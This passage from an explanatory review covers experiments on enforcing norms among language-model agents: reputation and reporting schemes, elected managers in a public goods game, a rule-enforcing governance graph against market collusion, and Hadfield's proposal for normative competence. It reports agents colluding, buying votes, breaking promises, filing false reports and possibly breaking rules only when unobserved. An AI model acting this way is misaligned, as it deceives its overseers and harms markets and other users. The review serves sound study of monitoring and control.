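| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.36 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 6.83 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.62 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.83 |

Among the retrained chatbots, Backfire scored 0.72, worse than chance and worse than removing everyone who was reported, because it expelled good agents for honest mistakes or for errors by the checker. It did best by a wide margin when bad agents had instructions to flood the platform with false reports, since those agents were soon removed. EscRepVote never removes an agent for a false report, so it is slower against such a flood, but it ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations. An operator that doesn't know what kind of bad agent to expect has good reason to prefer EscRepVote.

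The exact scores are less reliable than the ranking. In a second set of runs, with four repetitions instead of eight, the same version of EscRepVote scored 3.40 in the first column instead of 2.76. The checker is also a weak point, because it is a very small model and Ye and Steinhardt did not test bad agents that try to deceive it. Its small size does mean that checks take little compute.

### A duty to report

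None of the five mechanisms penalises an agent for failing to report a violation. An agent that sees one and does nothing keeps its starting reputation, and under Backfire it is safer than an agent that reports. The good agents reported violations because they were instructed to. An owner who told an agent to ignore everything but its own sales would lose nothing and would benefit from other agents' reports.

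Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that many violations might go unreported, and they suggest compulsory review for future work. To stay on the platform, an agent would have to review the actions of another agent, chosen at random, every few rounds. This would be a metanorm enforced by the platform. It would avoid some of the difficulties of Axelrod's version, because it would be clear which agent had the duty to review, and no peer would have to punish a bystander. Random assignment would also make it harder for agents to choose which competitor to accuse.

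A duty to submit a review is easy to enforce, but a lazy agent can approve everyone. To prevent that, the platform would have to penalise reviewers for violations they miss, which gives them a reason to accuse. Suppose a reviewer loses *F* for a false report and *L* for a missed violation. If it thinks the other agent broke a rule with probability *p*, it does better to report when

*p* > *F*/(*F* + *L*).

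If the penalties for missing a violation and for making a false report are equal, the reviewer reports when a violation is more likely than not. If the penalty for missing a violation is three times as large, it reports when the probability of a violation is above 25%, and so accuses some agents that are probably innocent by its own estimate.

To find out what reviewers missed, the platform must also check some agents that nobody reported, which uses up part of the effort that reports were supposed to save. If it rechecks one favourable review in ten, the penalty for a missed violation has to be ten times as large to have the same average effect, which is harsh on an honest reviewer that overlooks something. Paying a small bonus for accurate reports, another of Ye and Steinhardt's suggestions, avoids punishing silence. But like the bounty in Köster and colleagues' berry world, it lets enforcers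 profit when others break the rules.

### Managers who stand for election

A group can instead give one member, a manager, the power to punish. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, using a public goods game with five language-model agents. The agents ran on versions of GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Qwen that have since been superseded. Each agent received 20 tokens a round. The manager could see what each agent contributed, while the others saw only the total. The manager could spend up to 10 tokens of its own earnings on punishment and up to 10 on rewards. Each token spent took three tokens from the agent being punished or gave three to the agent being rewarded. In the version with elections, the group voted for a manager every five rounds.

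Seyedin and colleagues report that Grok agents contributed something in 16% of cases without a manager and in 100% with one. For Qwen agents, the figure rose from 0% to between 56% and 76%. But only the groups with managers could exchange messages. In a separate test, messages alone raised Grok's figure from 4.5% to 95% and Qwen's to 62%, so most of the improvement may have come from communication.

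Groups that mixed five of the six models give a fairer comparison, because agents could talk in all of them. With an elected manager, agents cooperated in at least 99% of cases, counting even a one-token contribution as cooperation. Without one, the rate was 9 to 19.5 percentage points lower in the five mixtures that included Qwen, and almost unchanged in the sixth. Managers therefore seem to help when a group contains determined free riders.

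Paying managers a salary of 5 tokens a round created a different problem, because agents then offered more private deals in return for votes.

| Deals offered per 100 turns | Without a salary | With a salary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Qwen | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Gemini | 0 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

The two sides kept only 18% of the deals that Seyedin and colleagues could trace to the end. Some agents also broke more promises about what they would contribute when they no longer learned who had punished them or why. The share of broken promises rose from zero to 2.0% for Claude, 2.4% for GPT-4o and 4.3% for Grok. Qwen broke about 21% of its promises with or without this information.

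Elections did little to discipline managers. Groups running a single model never replaced their first manager in 27 elections, and mixed groups did so in 4 of 48. Opponents split their votes among several challengers, so the incumbent could win without a majority. Some of these managers may have deserved to stay. But a manager that saves its tokens by not punishing is a second-order free rider, and voters who can't see individual contributions are unlikely to notice.

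Each condition was run only five times, and the study reports no measure of variation between runs. The results may vary a good deal, since Gemini's cooperation rate with no manager and no messages was 96% in one set of runs and 55.5% in another. The differences of 2 to 4 points in broken promises could easily be noise, but the near absence of turnover is harder to attribute to noise.

### A published rulebook

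A program that enforces rules gains nothing by leaving them unenforced. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested such a program in a simulated market where two companies, both run by language models, sold the same two products. The companies chose how much of each to produce, and prices fell as total output rose. The companies could not talk to each other, but such companies often still divide the market by each specialising in one product, which lets them avoid competition.

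Before the market opens, the operator publishes a list of the states a company can be in and the events that move it from one to another. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call this a governance graph. A company starts as active and may then receive a warning, a fine or a suspension. Fines are 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. A company that returns to competitive behaviour for two rounds can earn a credit that reduces its penalty.

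One program, the Oracle, looks for signs of collusion in public data, such as one company dominating a product. Another, the Controller, applies only the penalties that the graph allows and records each step in a permanent log. Neither uses a language model. Colluding is a losing choice if

*p* × *S* ≥ the extra profit from collusion,

where *p* is the probability that collusion leads to a penalty and *S* is the expected size of that penalty. If dividing the market adds $300 a round and the Oracle catches a quarter of cases, the penalty must average at least $1,200.

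The study compared 90 runs with this system, 90 with no rules and 90 in which the prompts simply prohibited collusion. The runs used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, alone or in pairs.

| | No rules | Prohibition in the prompt | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average level of collusion (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

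The prohibition barely helped, and GPT-5 Mini companies colluded more with it than without it. The governance graph reduced collusion for every model and pair through constant enforcement, with 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions over the 90 runs.

It is less certain that customers gained. The study measured collusion by how far each company specialised and how far one company dominated each product, and the Oracle looked for the same two signs. Companies could have learned to avoid these signs while keeping prices high in some other way, a risk that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues recognise. The drop in profit doesn't show that customers gained, because it includes the fines. Companies under the governance graph also received a notice every round with their status and advice on how to recover it. A version with notices but no fines would show how much the penalties achieved.

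No company in this market has to report or punish another, so the second-order free-rider problem does not arise among them. The remaining risk is that whoever writes the graph could write rules that favour one company. A public log would not reveal this, because it only shows outsiders whether the Controller followed its rules.

An operator may be able to prevent some violations without punishing anyone. In Ng and Shen's simulated market, the best of eight arrangements was a mediator that traders could ask to carry out an exchange for them. The traders proposed and voted on its instructions at the start. The mediator completed both sides' deliveries in a single transaction, so neither trader could take the goods and give nothing back. Ng and Shen then improved the prompts of hostile agents through six versions, and the most damaging version lowered honest traders' earnings by 13.3%. A mediator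 can only prevent violations this way in exchanges it controls, so it can't make a company compete or an advertiser tell the truth.

### Agents that join human institutions

Automatic enforcement works best when a program can recognise a violation, but many human norms are too vague or changeable for that. The legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield argues that AI agents should learn to read these norms as people do, and should help enforce them. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute sets out the proposal, which builds on her earlier work with the political scientist Barry Weingast.

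In Hadfield and Weingast's theory, a social order needs people who are willing to punish violations and who agree on what deserves punishment. Small societies can reach that agreement through conversation, but larger ones need a classification institution, such as a court, to state publicly what is acceptable. Ordinary people can still do most of the punishing, by criticising violators or refusing to do business with them.

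Suppose an AI agent chooses suppliers for a large shop, and one supplier has ignored a court order. Many human buyers would avoid that supplier. If AI agents replace them and consider only price and quality, the supplier has less reason to obey the court. Hadfield therefore wants agents to join the boycott, and to treat punishing violators as something others expect of them. That expectation is close to a metanorm, although the proposal doesn't specify penalties for agents that ignore it.

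Such an agent would need "normative competence", the ability to notice sanctions, work out which behaviour caused them and adjust. A competent agent could still be untrustworthy, because it could learn to break rules only when nobody is likely to notice. The proposal therefore adds a separate measure of compliance, which counts the punishable acts an agent commits beyond the number expected in a stable, rule-following community, whether or not anyone punishes them.

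Hadfield proposes Model Specification Institutions to tell agents what counts as a violation. Citizens' assemblies, juries or expert panels would write standards and judge examples, and agents could train on these judgments or request a ruling while they work. The members would come from democratic procedures, not from AI companies. A trade association could set up one for shops that choose to join, and a state could run one to clarify what its laws require.

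So far no experiment has tested this proposal, and it leaves open how communities would settle their disagreements. One of the essay's examples is a salesperson who insults a racial group or a political party. Some communities would want agents to stop buying from that supplier, while others would consider the remarks irrelevant to business. Hadfield doesn't want agents to enforce "partisan norms not reflective of broader consensus or legal rights", but people often disagree about which norms are partisan. A shop that sells to both kinds of community would also need to know whose ruling applies.

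Voluntary institutions face the same difficulty as the communities in Hilbe and colleagues' experiment, because a shop can leave an institution if its rules are inconvenient. Compulsory institutions give whoever controls them a great deal of power. People carry out a boycott unevenly, and some always doubt the accusation. But if thousands of purchasing agents follow the same ruling, a mistake could cut a supplier off from most of its customers within minutes, so the supplier would need a way to appeal before the boycott began.

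The proposal also describes citizens and businesses that reject unlawful orders, and support others who do so, as a protection against governments that try to weaken democracy. A government that captured the official institution could have it declare those citizens and businesses violators. Agents that always followed the institution's rulings would then punish them and, if the rulings included a metanorm, anyone who kept trading with them. To keep that protection, agents would need permission to stop enforcing an institution's rulings once it had lost its authority, and some way to recognise when that had happened, such as checking the rulings against independent courts.
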